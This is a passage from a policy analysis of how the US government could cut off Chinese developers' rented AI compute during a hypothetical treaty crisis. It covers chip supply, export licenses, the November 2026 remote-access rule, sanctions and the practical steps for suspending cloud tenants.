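American operators may be just as important when measured by number of chips. The Johor cluster that Oracle provides to ByteDance was the largest single uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute. The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. In January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer at Oracle and Google, though this may have changed. ChinaTalk later asked all four major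 American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

The third-country rentals with published chip counts make up only about 4 percent of the likely total, which is too small a share to infer who runs the rest. But the balance is probably shifting away from American operators, whose managers will have noticed why Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease.

If every large American cloud company expelled its Chinese tenants, those tenants could still rent elsewhere, but capacity would be scarcer and more expensive. The five companies in Epoch AI's figure own 71 percent of about 20 million H100 equivalents, which leaves nearly 6 million. Excluding what Chinese firms own leaves about 4 million, four times what those firms now rent. Other American companies, such as CoreWeave, own some of that capacity, and most of it already has customers.

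### The supply of chips

Third-country operators have far less choice about whose chips they buy. Most of the chips in the AI hubs that the Oxford researchers studied came from Nvidia, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Every publicly identified chip in the known Chinese rentals is also from Nvidia. An operator could try AMD or Google instead, but these are American companies under the same export law. Huawei is the obvious alternative outside American control, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Tan notes that Chinese suppliers are very short of chips to export.

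Chips suit this kind of pressure because they are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call chips excludable because a supplier can keep them from someone, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. They also note that a few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon.

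Nvidia has already used its position as a supplier to influence whom data-center operators serve. Early in November 2026, before the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule, Nvidia told operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Nvidia doesn't control tenant accounts at these sites, but the operators depend on it for their next order. The limit still allowed nearly half of an operator's business to be Chinese, and Tom's Hardware reported that its effectiveness was unclear. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that Nvidia had said months earlier that it had no objection to Aolani's deal with ByteDance. Washington cannot assume that Nvidia will turn away Chinese business unless the government requires it to.

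The more chips an operator still wants, the more pressure it feels. When Aolani planned its large cluster, nearly all of its future business depended on deliveries that Nvidia or BIS could stop. An operator in that position would probably suspend a tenant if Washington asked. But an operator that has finished building, has leased every chip to one Chinese company for five years, and has no plans to expand might well refuse, or at least delay until its lawyers had gone through the contract. If it obeyed, it would lose its only customer and might default on its loans, whereas the spare parts, support and future orders it would lose by refusing would hurt it more slowly.

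Washington shares this power with allies. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but nearly all of them come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. This dependence would matter little in a crisis lasting weeks, because Nvidia decides where finished chips go. Over several years, allied governments could weaken American leverage by letting Chinese chipmakers buy the equipment they need to replace Nvidia's products.

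### The reach of American law

American law gives Washington power over American cloud companies and over American chips, even when foreign companies use them. Since November 2026, foreign companies have needed a BIS license to give Chinese firms a large amount of remote computing power using covered American chips (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

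Export law had already cut off an American AI company's foreign customers that year. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed licenses to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

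The case concerned finished models. A cloud operator has far fewer customers for large clusters than Anthropic has users, so it could probably target a suspension more precisely. But it would face the same problem if the tenant rented through a reseller. The safest way to comply would be to block the reseller's whole allocation, which would also cut off any customers who had nothing to do with China.

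U.S. export law also covers American chips in Chinese-run data centers, but it is weakest there because the people who control access work for Chinese companies.

### What an American operator can learn about its tenant

Renting from an American company also exposes a developer to American intelligence, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The government could use either law to obtain data from a server that Oracle runs in Johor.

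An operator can tell from billing records how many chips a tenant had and for how long, without reading the tenant's files. Electricity use shows how hard the chips were working. The operator can then set an upper limit on the size of a training run by assuming that every chip worked at its peak speed for the whole rental.

A cluster of 36,000 B200s, the size Aolani planned, can do at most 7.0 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations a day, so it would need at least 71 days to pass a treaty cap of 5 × 10²⁶. If the tenant used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the minimum would be about 36 days. A developer that had rented the cluster for a month could not have broken the cap on those chips alone. It could still have used other clusters, but the rental records would narrow the dispute considerably.

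An intelligence agency could learn much more if it had the tenant's files. Analysts could use the training code and the run's settings to find out how many parameters the model has and how much text it is learning from, and they could test what the model can do with a copied checkpoint. Tan considers the value of such intelligence an open question. There is little public evidence that American agencies have collected any of it, and a careful tenant would encrypt its storage and keep its best methods off a foreign company's machines. But data must be decrypted while ordinary chips work on it, so encryption does not fully protect a tenant from the company that controls the servers.

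Fear of surveillance has not kept every Chinese firm away from American operators. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that the state-owned carrier China Telecom sought access to chips inside the United States through an arrangement similar to ByteDance's with Oracle. These companies apparently either thought access to good chips was worth the risk or planned to use the machines only for less sensitive work.

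Washington can learn much less about the tenants of third-country operators. It cannot use the surveillance law to compel a Malaysian company to hand over a tenant's data, and would need help from the host government, a willing employee or its own hackers. The November rule helps slightly, because chip suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data center's customers are Chinese. The answers may identify the tenants but will not show what they are training.

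The chokepoint and panopticon effects also conflict. A suspended tenant moves its work elsewhere, quite possibly to a site inside China where American agencies see much less. In the treaty crisis assumed here, Washington suspects a breach but lacks proof. After a suspension it would get no new evidence from that cluster, although the operator would still have the old records. If the tenant rents from an American company, there is a good case for preserving and examining those records before suspending the account. With a third-country operator, Washington loses less by acting early, because it was learning little anyway.

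### What Beijing could do with its own clouds

Beijing could not retaliate by cutting off an American developer's training, because the leading American developers do not seem to use Chinese clouds. OpenAI's computing power comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google and Meta mostly use their own. Small rentals could have escaped notice, but Chinese operators have little to offer a large American customer because export controls keep them from buying the best chips. Some American companies do use downloadable Chinese models, but Beijing cannot withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded and can run on its own machines.

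Beijing probably has the legal power to interfere with Chinese clouds abroad. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that scholars consider its effects comparable to those of the American surveillance laws. That law would help Beijing watch a Chinese cloud's customers. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is more useful for cutting them off, because it lets the government forbid organizations inside China to do business with a foreign company that it has put on a list. It is less clear whether such a ban binds a subsidiary in Singapore, but this may not matter much in practice, because the parent company in Hangzhou or Shenzhen controls the subsidiary and has strong reason to obey Beijing.

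A broad shutdown of Chinese cloud services abroad would mostly hurt people who are neither American nor AI developers. Alibaba has grown in Southeast Asia, where companies use Chinese clouds for websites, payments and business software. Chinese exporters depend on these clouds too. In 2017, more than 100 Chinese software companies were running their business abroad on Alibaba Cloud. A shutdown would damage Chinese firms and give foreign customers a reason to choose other suppliers.

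American policy has also reduced the number of services Beijing could cut off. In 2021, after pressure from the US government, TikTok announced that it would move its non-Chinese business from Alibaba's cloud to Amazon's. The move took one of the largest international services off Chinese infrastructure years before a treaty crisis would have made that urgent.

Even so, Chinese clouds in Southeast Asia could give Beijing some indirect influence. If Washington asked operators in Malaysia to suspend a Chinese developer, Beijing could warn the Malaysian government that compliance might lead Alibaba to withdraw service from local banks and retailers. Malaysia would have some reason to take the threat seriously, because outages spread quickly. When one Amazon data center in Virginia failed by accident in December 2021, mobile banking apps stopped responding and warehouses stopped operating. Malaysian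 companies could move to an American cloud, but moving a bank's systems takes months.

Using the threat would hurt Beijing in the long run. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries with a history of conflict with the United States or China were much less likely to host that country's clouds, even after accounting for trade. They think the most likely explanation is that governments deliberately avoid suppliers they do not trust. Washington faces the same risk, since a government that resented American pressure could welcome more Chinese data centers.

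Beijing may have more influence through Chinese companies as customers. An operator such as DayOne in Johor, which earns most of its revenue from one client, probably ByteDance, would want its government to resist a cut-off, and would probably find a sympathetic minister. This makes a cut-off harder, but it gives Beijing no way to stop an American training run. To hurt the United States directly, Beijing would have to use something other than cloud computing, most likely its rare earth exports.

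### How long the advantage will last

Washington's leverage depends on Chinese firms continuing to need American chips. Tan thinks this leverage is already declining, since Beijing has pushed its technology companies towards domestic chips and responded without enthusiasm when Washington allowed sales of the H200. He also points out that Chinese firms have less need to buy second-tier chips while they can rent first-tier ones. A cut-off would end those rentals and might make export licenses for chips like the H200 more valuable in a negotiation.

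The November rule also reduces this leverage. If it drives Chinese tenants out of foreign data centers over the next year, it will slow Chinese AI development, but Washington will have less rented compute to threaten to cut off when a treaty comes under strain.

Chinese chip production will probably not close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But a single protected training run needs far less compute than national parity would. Continuing the run in the earlier example at one-third of its original speed would take about 27,000 H100 equivalents. By ChinaTalk's count, China had acquired 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips by April 2026, each with about three-quarters of an H100's peak speed. About 35,000 of them would be enough in theory, if a developer could get them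 into one cluster and make its software run well on them.

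## Revoking export licenses and ordering providers to stop

Washington can stop a rental by requiring a license for something the operator does or buys and then withholding that license. Sanctions can go further and forbid all dealings with a named company. Officials have six instruments to choose from. The times in the table are estimates based on how agencies have used each one before.

| Instrument | Who acts | Who must obey | Time to take effect | How a company can contest it |
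|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | A senior BIS official | The company that receives it | Same day | Apply for a license |
| License suspension or revocation | BIS | The license holder | Same day | Appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS |
| Entity List designation | A committee of several departments | Anyone supplying the listed company with goods under US export law | Days | Ask the committee for removal |
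| Emergency-powers sanctions | The president, then the Treasury | Americans and American companies | Same day under an existing order, otherwise days or weeks | Petition the Treasury, or sue |
| New regulation | BIS | Everyone who handles the goods | Months to write, days to take effect | Send comments, or sue on narrow grounds |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Whoever the law names | Months or years | Sue on constitutional grounds |

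### Letters to individual companies

BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell a named company that a specified transaction now needs a license. A deputy assistant secretary, or someone acting for that official, can give the notice by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS only has to find an unacceptable risk of a use that the regulations restrict. It does not have to prove a violation or publish the letter.

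BIS has used such letters to stop far more business than a single rental. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, now needed a license, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In May BIS sent letters to makers of chip-design software, then withdrew them about five weeks later as part of a trade deal with Beijing. Being able to withdraw a letter that quickly would be useful in a treaty crisis, because the accused developer might turn out to be innocent.

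Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS can now notify a company by letter that specified items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a data center that serves Chinese firms on a large scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The letter requires a license for a transfer of chips, so sending one to Nvidia and Dell about an operator would stop that operator's next delivery. A letter to the operator itself is less certain to stop a tenant's training run that is already under way, because the operator could argue that it isn't transferring anything.

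### Suspending or revoking a license

Under section 750.8 of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any export license without notice. It can also stop a shipment at any stage and order the return of goods already on their way. The license holder can appeal to the Under Secretary, but normally has to obey in the meantime.

The effect of revoking a license depends on what it permits. Most chip licenses permit a delivery, so revoking one after half the chips have arrived stops only the other half, and the chips already delivered keep running. A license to keep serving a Chinese tenant is more useful in a crisis, because an operator that continued the service even a day after BIS revoked the license would be in violation. BIS had no rule calling for such licenses until November 2026.

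Some license conditions still apply after delivery. A January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, required the final recipient to screen remote users and block unauthorized ones. BIS could penalize a breach of such a condition without revoking the license.

In an emergency, BIS's enforcement chief can issue a harsher order that bans a company from dealing in goods under US export controls for up to 180 days. BIS does not have to hear the company's side first, but it needs evidence that the company is about to violate export law. Breaching an AI treaty is not in itself an export violation, so BIS would need evidence of one, such as a false statement about who was using the chips.

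### Putting a company on the Entity List

Anyone supplying specified American-controlled goods to a foreign company on the Entity List needs a license. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies are listed. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Commerce announced Huawei's listing on May 15, 2019, and it took effect the next day. Within a week, Commerce had issued a temporary license so that customers could keep existing Huawei networks running, which suggests that officials had planned little for the side effects.

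Adding a tenant to the list might not end its rental, because the list restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and a tenant who uses a machine over the internet may receive none of these. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet the report that the November rule might delay its next model suggests it was still renting abroad almost two years later.

Listing the operator should work better. Suppliers would need a license to send it new accelerators, spare parts and some software updates, and its lenders would notice the listing. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that it might list foreign companies for training models on behalf of Chinese firms, if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI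 Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Commerce may also use listings and import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule.

A listed company can try to keep renting compute through a subsidiary. BIS closed this route in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended each listing to any company at least half owned by the listed firm. Six weeks later, following trade talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). It has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). While the rule is suspended, officials have to name each subsidiary they want to reach, and a tenant can create new ones faster than a committee can list them.

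### Sanctions under emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and companies after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The president signs an executive order, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) usually names the companies it covers. Responding to a breach of an AI treaty would probably require a new order, though lawyers could draft one before a crisis.

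IEEPA covers services directly, so Washington would not have to show that renting out a chip counts as exporting it. In June 2024, for example, OFAC banned Americans from providing certain cloud-based business software to anyone in Russia and gave them three months to stop. A similar order could bar American companies from renting accelerators to one Chinese developer, whether the machines were in Virginia or Johor.

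Full blocking sanctions would do much more damage. American companies would have to freeze the developer's property and stop all business with it and any company it owned by half or more. If Tencent were sanctioned, for example, Riot Games, a large video-game company it owns in Los Angeles, could operate only with the Treasury's permission. An order limited to computing services would avoid this.

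Sanctions normally bind an American company's foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. If Oracle served its Johor customers through a Malaysian subsidiary, the order would have to explicitly include foreign subsidiaries to cover it. OFAC cannot give orders to a third-country operator like Aolani, but it can threaten to sanction the operator for helping a sanctioned tenant. Few banks would keep lending to an operator under that threat.

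Companies have a better chance in court against an order to stop service than against export controls. In 2020 the Trump administration used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to forbid several services to TikTok, including internet hosting in the United States. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because the act protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as films and publications. A Chinese developer could argue that its training text and model deserve the same protection. The argument seems weak for a training cluster, but it might delay the order.

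### The November 2026 remote-access rule

A new regulation takes longer to write than a letter, but it can bind every operator at once. Congress has exempted BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments before a rule takes effect. BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16, 2026, put it into effect three days later, and accepted comments until January 19, 2027. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm took this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

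The rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It covered advanced chips and the weights (the trained parameters) of some closed AI models. It required a license for chip exports worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips some operators could receive in each country. Companies were due to comply by May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) lists the rule's complexity and the harm it did to diplomatic relations among the administration's reasons. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the November rule removed it.

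Section 744.24, the main provision of the new rule, requires a license for anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, if they know that the destination is a data center giving Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or Macau, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore is covered. The same applies to companies from the other countries in Country Group D:5, the US arms embargo list. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in all.

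The rule applies to operators because export regulations count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the item. If an operator buys accelerators for Japanese customers and later rents them to Tencent, then on BIS's reading it has transferred the chips and needs a license. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that the rule has no exception for American operators. Oracle therefore needs a license for a large Chinese tenant in Johor, just as Aolani does.

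American law covers the chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. An advanced chip covered by this rule stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server.

**The threshold.** A license becomes necessary above 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. The aggregate figure is the sum over all the chips to which Chinese companies have access:

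12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3

Crossing the threshold therefore takes 334 B200s, or 758 of the older H100s, as the National Law Review (2026) calculates. Aolani's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s would have an aggregate TPP of about 1.3 billion, 108 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would reach about seven times the threshold if they are B200s, and the 15,000 chips that Tencent reportedly uses near Osaka would reach 45 times.

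The threshold is very low for a rule about frontier training. At 40 percent utilization, 334 B200s would need about five years for a run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations and more than fifty years for one of 5 × 10²⁶. A treaty cap on training would not cover a cluster of that size. The rule also covers fine-tuning and routine use of finished models, so BIS will have to consider many rentals that would hardly matter in a treaty crisis.

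**Linked data centers.** A developer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one job over several small sites, because BIS adds together the compute at linked data centers. Data centers are linked if they share resources and work as a single system, and a digital connection is enough to link them. A developer would need 109 unlinked data centers to collect 36,000 B200s in lots of 333, and using them together for one training run would link them.

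A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of where the chips are going, but export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The supplier has to collect information on how the data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies from China directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator's ignorance therefore no longer protects its supplier, and shell companies become riskier to sell to.

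The requirement also covers rentals through an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as extending it to customers outside the listed countries that train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. Read literally, this could cover a Singaporean start-up that trains its own model on rented chips and sells access to a bank in Shanghai. BIS will probably have to narrow the wording or choose not to enforce it in such cases.

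**Recommender systems.** A data center does not need a license for computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests existing content or products, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This exception could matter a lot to ByteDance, which needs a great deal of compute to choose videos for its users. The system must be both designed and used exclusively for recommendations, and a system that generates new content does not qualify. The same accelerators can also train language models, so an inspector would need usage records to tell whether a cluster had been used only for recommendations.

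**Existing tenants.** Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future chip exports, The Vanguard USA reported. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no stated presumption for or against approval. Under a long-standing executive order, the government has 90 days to decide an export license application or refer it to the president. Officials can therefore end many rentals by not deciding before February 17. An operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting then, and one that applied at Christmas probably would be.

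The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Holland & Knight also describes a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which other law firms' summaries leave out. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the first five countries if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on each shipment. Aolani has no such exemption, so it would need a license to receive its B200s in Malaysia, whoever its tenant was.

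### The older rule about chips "for an entity"

Aolani's plan has a further problem. Since November 17, 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This clearly covers chips delivered to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia. BIS confirmed this in guidance dated May 31, 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes.

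In November BIS said that the same words also cover some rentals. It reads them to mean that a supplier sends chips "for" a Chinese company if that company directly or indirectly buys them, or if it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's total compute. This test has no minimum size. A data center that rented 60 of its 100 B200s to Tencent would fall under the older section but not the new one, while one that rented out 1,000 of its 10,000 B200s to Tencent would fall only under the new section. Aolani's planned cluster would fall under both.

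Nvidia's own limit on operators' Chinese business, announced earlier that month, corresponds closely to this test. Nvidia may have known what was coming.

BIS also claims that its reading has been correct since 2023, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. This will have surprised many operators, because in May 2025 BIS had described model training for Chinese companies at foreign data centers as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use. That would be an odd description of training that was already illegal whenever the Chinese company was the main user. The National Law Review treats the new position as retroactive and is sarcastic about it.

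Still, Washington could use an old violation as leverage in a crisis. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, which can reach twice the value of the transaction. An operator that spent $500 million on servers for a Chinese tenant in 2024 might face a claim of up to $1 billion. It might well agree to suspend the tenant in return for a settlement, even if its lawyers thought BIS was wrong.

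### Accelerators inside the United States

None of this covers compute that a Chinese company rents inside the United States. Installing chips in Texas is still not an export, and it is not an in-country transfer either, because the regulations define that as a change within a foreign country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes the control as applying to data centers outside the United States. A developer that lost its cluster in Johor in February could therefore rent an identical one in Texas without breaking the new rule.

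Washington could still use other powers. Export regulations restrict what Americans may do to support military-intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction abroad, and BIS reminded companies in May 2025 that such support can include helping to train an AI model. If officials suspected such a use, they could tell an American operator that it needed a license to continue. Alleging that a developer had exceeded a treaty's training cap would not be enough, because a very large model may have no military purpose. For an ordinary commercial model, the president would probably have to rely on IEEPA or persuasion.

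The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access more directly by adding it to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access broadly as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. That would let BIS require a license when a developer in Shanghai uses a machine in Texas. BIS would still have to write the rule, including any threshold and exceptions.

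The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. After the vote, Li (2026) wrote in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that geography no longer limited American controls on AI computing. This was premature, because the Senate had not passed the bill, and it is still not law. If it is not enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

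### Whether BIS has the authority

The unfinished bill weakens BIS's legal position. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. Ten months after the House vote, BIS issued a rule that depends on it already having much of that authority.

BIS had also taken the opposite view in an earlier advisory opinion, which cloud companies have relied on for years. It wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. It reasoned that the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. This reasoning fits accelerator rental well. A developer in Shanghai sends data to a machine in Malaysia and receives results, while the chip stays in Malaysia.

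BIS can reply that it is controlling the chip rather than the service. American regulations have long restricted what foreign buyers may do with sensitive equipment. For example, an exporter may need a license to sell a machine tool to a missile factory, even if anyone else in the same city may buy it without one. On this view, a data center with Chinese tenants is another restricted use. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA.

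This argument is fairly strong for new deliveries. When Nvidia ships B200s to an operator that it knows will rent them to ByteDance, there is an export and a known use, and BIS may restrict both. The argument is also reasonably strong when an operator replaces its Japanese tenants with Chinese ones, because the use of the chips changes.

It is much weaker for a rental that began before the rule. Suppose an operator bought chips in 2025, rented 30 percent of them to Alibaba and has changed nothing since. The chips left the United States lawfully, their use has not changed, and Alibaba's share is too small for the 50 percent test. BIS still requires the operator to obtain a license by February 17, but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. A cut-off during a training run would often depend on this weaker part of the rule.

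A court might never decide the matter. Congress has exempted most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company generally has to show that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers under the statute. Courts rarely accept the second argument. The Hong Kong textile group Esquel made it after BIS put one of its companies on the Entity List, but in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing. The remote-access rule is easier to challenge because of BIS's earlier opinion, but an operator that hopes to buy more Nvidia chips has good reason not to sue BIS, since it needs the agency's licenses to get them.

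The most likely challenger is an operator that has all the chips it needs and one Chinese tenant paying for them. It could also wait for BIS to seek a penalty and then defend itself by challenging the rule. Even a case it eventually lost might outlast the 179-day training run in the earlier example. If a judge suspended the rule during the case, the tenant could finish its work.

### What Washington could withdraw in a later crisis

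Whatever its legal weaknesses, the rule gives Washington licenses to revoke. Suppose BIS licenses operators that hold half of the million or so H100 equivalents that Chinese firms may now rent, and a treaty crisis begins in the summer of 2027. BIS could suspend those licenses in a day, and the operators would have to cut off about 500,000 H100 equivalents or risk penalties. If BIS had refused every application, Chinese developers would have lost that compute in February, and by the summer Washington would have little left to threaten to cut off.

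Refusal slows Chinese training immediately and does not depend on anyone acting quickly later. But a developer that has already lost its foreign compute has less to lose by breaking a treaty. BIS also chose refusal when it returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's H200 applications without action, which left Washington with no licenses to revoke later.

If BIS grants licenses, it could write them with a later crisis in mind. A license might name the tenant, limit the number of chips and require the operator to keep usage records that inspectors could examine. It might also last only six months. Declining to renew a license is less confrontational than revoking one, and easier for a foreign operator to explain to its customer. But the tenant would know the expiry date and could copy its checkpoints well before then.

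The applications would be valuable because operators will have to tell BIS whom they serve and on what scale. Suppliers will also report each month the quantity and type of chips that American companies receive in the five listed countries. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA, but Malaysia does not have to share those figures with Washington.

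Revocation would work best against third-country operators and American operators abroad. BIS would have no license to revoke for a Chinese customer renting compute in Texas, or for a cluster in Malaysia used only to recommend videos. The managers of a Chinese-owned data center would probably ignore a revocation.

After a revocation, an employee has to block the account, even at an operator that needs BIS's goodwill. A manager in Johor might do that within minutes of receiving the notice, or first ask the company's lawyers whether the contract allows it.

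## Suspending accounts and terminating contracts

An operator that decides to obey an order can usually stop a tenant's work the same day. Settling the contract takes longer, because it may have five years left to run and the tenant may have paid in advance. An operator that expects a large claim for damages may hesitate to stop the work.

### Working out who the tenant is

An order might name ByteDance and extend to every company it controls, but the operator's records might show only a Singaporean customer with a local director. Somebody has to establish that ByteDance controls that customer before the staff can block the account.

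Know-your-customer checks often establish only that the customer exists. Sinnet, the Chinese company that runs Amazon's cloud region in Beijing, asks customers for documents such as a business license or a government ID, and can suspend the accounts of those who don't provide them. A business license doesn't show who ultimately owns the company, who pays its bills or whose engineers use the machines.

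An operator can investigate who is behind an account by tracing shareholder records to the ultimate parent company, comparing the name on the bank transfers with the name on the contract, and checking where users sign in. Much of this evidence is weak. Engineers who write to the help desk in Chinese during Beijing office hours could easily be Malaysian, Singaporean or Taiwanese, because those places share Beijing's time zone and have many Chinese speakers. An operator that relied on such signs would suspend some innocent customers.

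The checks are easier for the largest clusters, because very few companies can afford 36,000 B200s and the negotiations take months. Tan suggests applying strict checks first to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing any renter whose compute passes a set threshold. Operators would do most of the work, because BIS already struggles to check on hardware exports, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

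If a cloud operator has traced a tenant's owners before signing the contract, it can act within hours on an order to cut the tenant off. If it starts tracing them only when the order arrives, it may spend weeks requesting documents from, for example, a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and the requests will warn the tenant.

### Stopping the work

The provider's staff begin by blocking the tenant's passwords and the access keys its programs use to sign in. Some systems also issue temporary keys that stay valid for hours, which the staff have to cancel separately. These steps alone don't stop a training run that is already under way, because it doesn't need anybody to be signed in, so it could finish while its owner is locked out.

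The tenant may also have programmed the run to send every new checkpoint to a server in China. The staff should therefore cut the cluster's outside network connection before they touch the machines.

The staff can then shut the machines down in an orderly way or abruptly. An orderly shutdown gives programs a few minutes' warning, which many training programs use to save a final checkpoint. An abrupt shutdown destroys any work done since the last save, but developers save often, so the tenant might lose only an hour of training. The orderly method puts less strain on the equipment and leaves inspectors with a more complete record. Either way, the staff can confirm from the electricity meters that the work has stopped, since idle accelerators draw much less power than busy ones.

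The operator also has to decide what to do with the stored data. Deleting it would destroy evidence and barely slow a developer that has copies at home. Locking it makes more sense when the tenant may turn out to be innocent, because inspectors can still examine it and the tenant can later resume from it. At a typical price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a 45-terabyte checkpoint costs only about $900 a month. But many cloud services erase the drives inside a server as soon as they release it for the next customer, so staff must copy those drives before releasing the machine.

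### Shared services, reserved clusters and leased halls

An operator's options for cutting off a tenant depend on what the tenant rents. The times in the table are rough estimates for a willing operator or landlord that already knows who the tenant is.

| | Shared cloud service | Reserved cluster | Leased hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tenant rents | Machines by the hour, from a pool that many customers use | A whole cluster, for years | Space, power and cooling for its own servers |
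| Who controls the accounts | The operator | The operator, or the tenant if it runs its own sign-in system | The tenant |
| Quickest way to stop a run | Suspend the account and stop its machines | Switch off the servers through the management network | Cut the power |
| Time needed | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours to days |
| Who else may lose service | A reseller's other customers | People who use the tenant's finished models | Other tenants on the same power supply |

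On a shared cloud service, the operator's own software starts and stops every machine, so suspending an account is routine. Operators do it every day to customers who don't pay.

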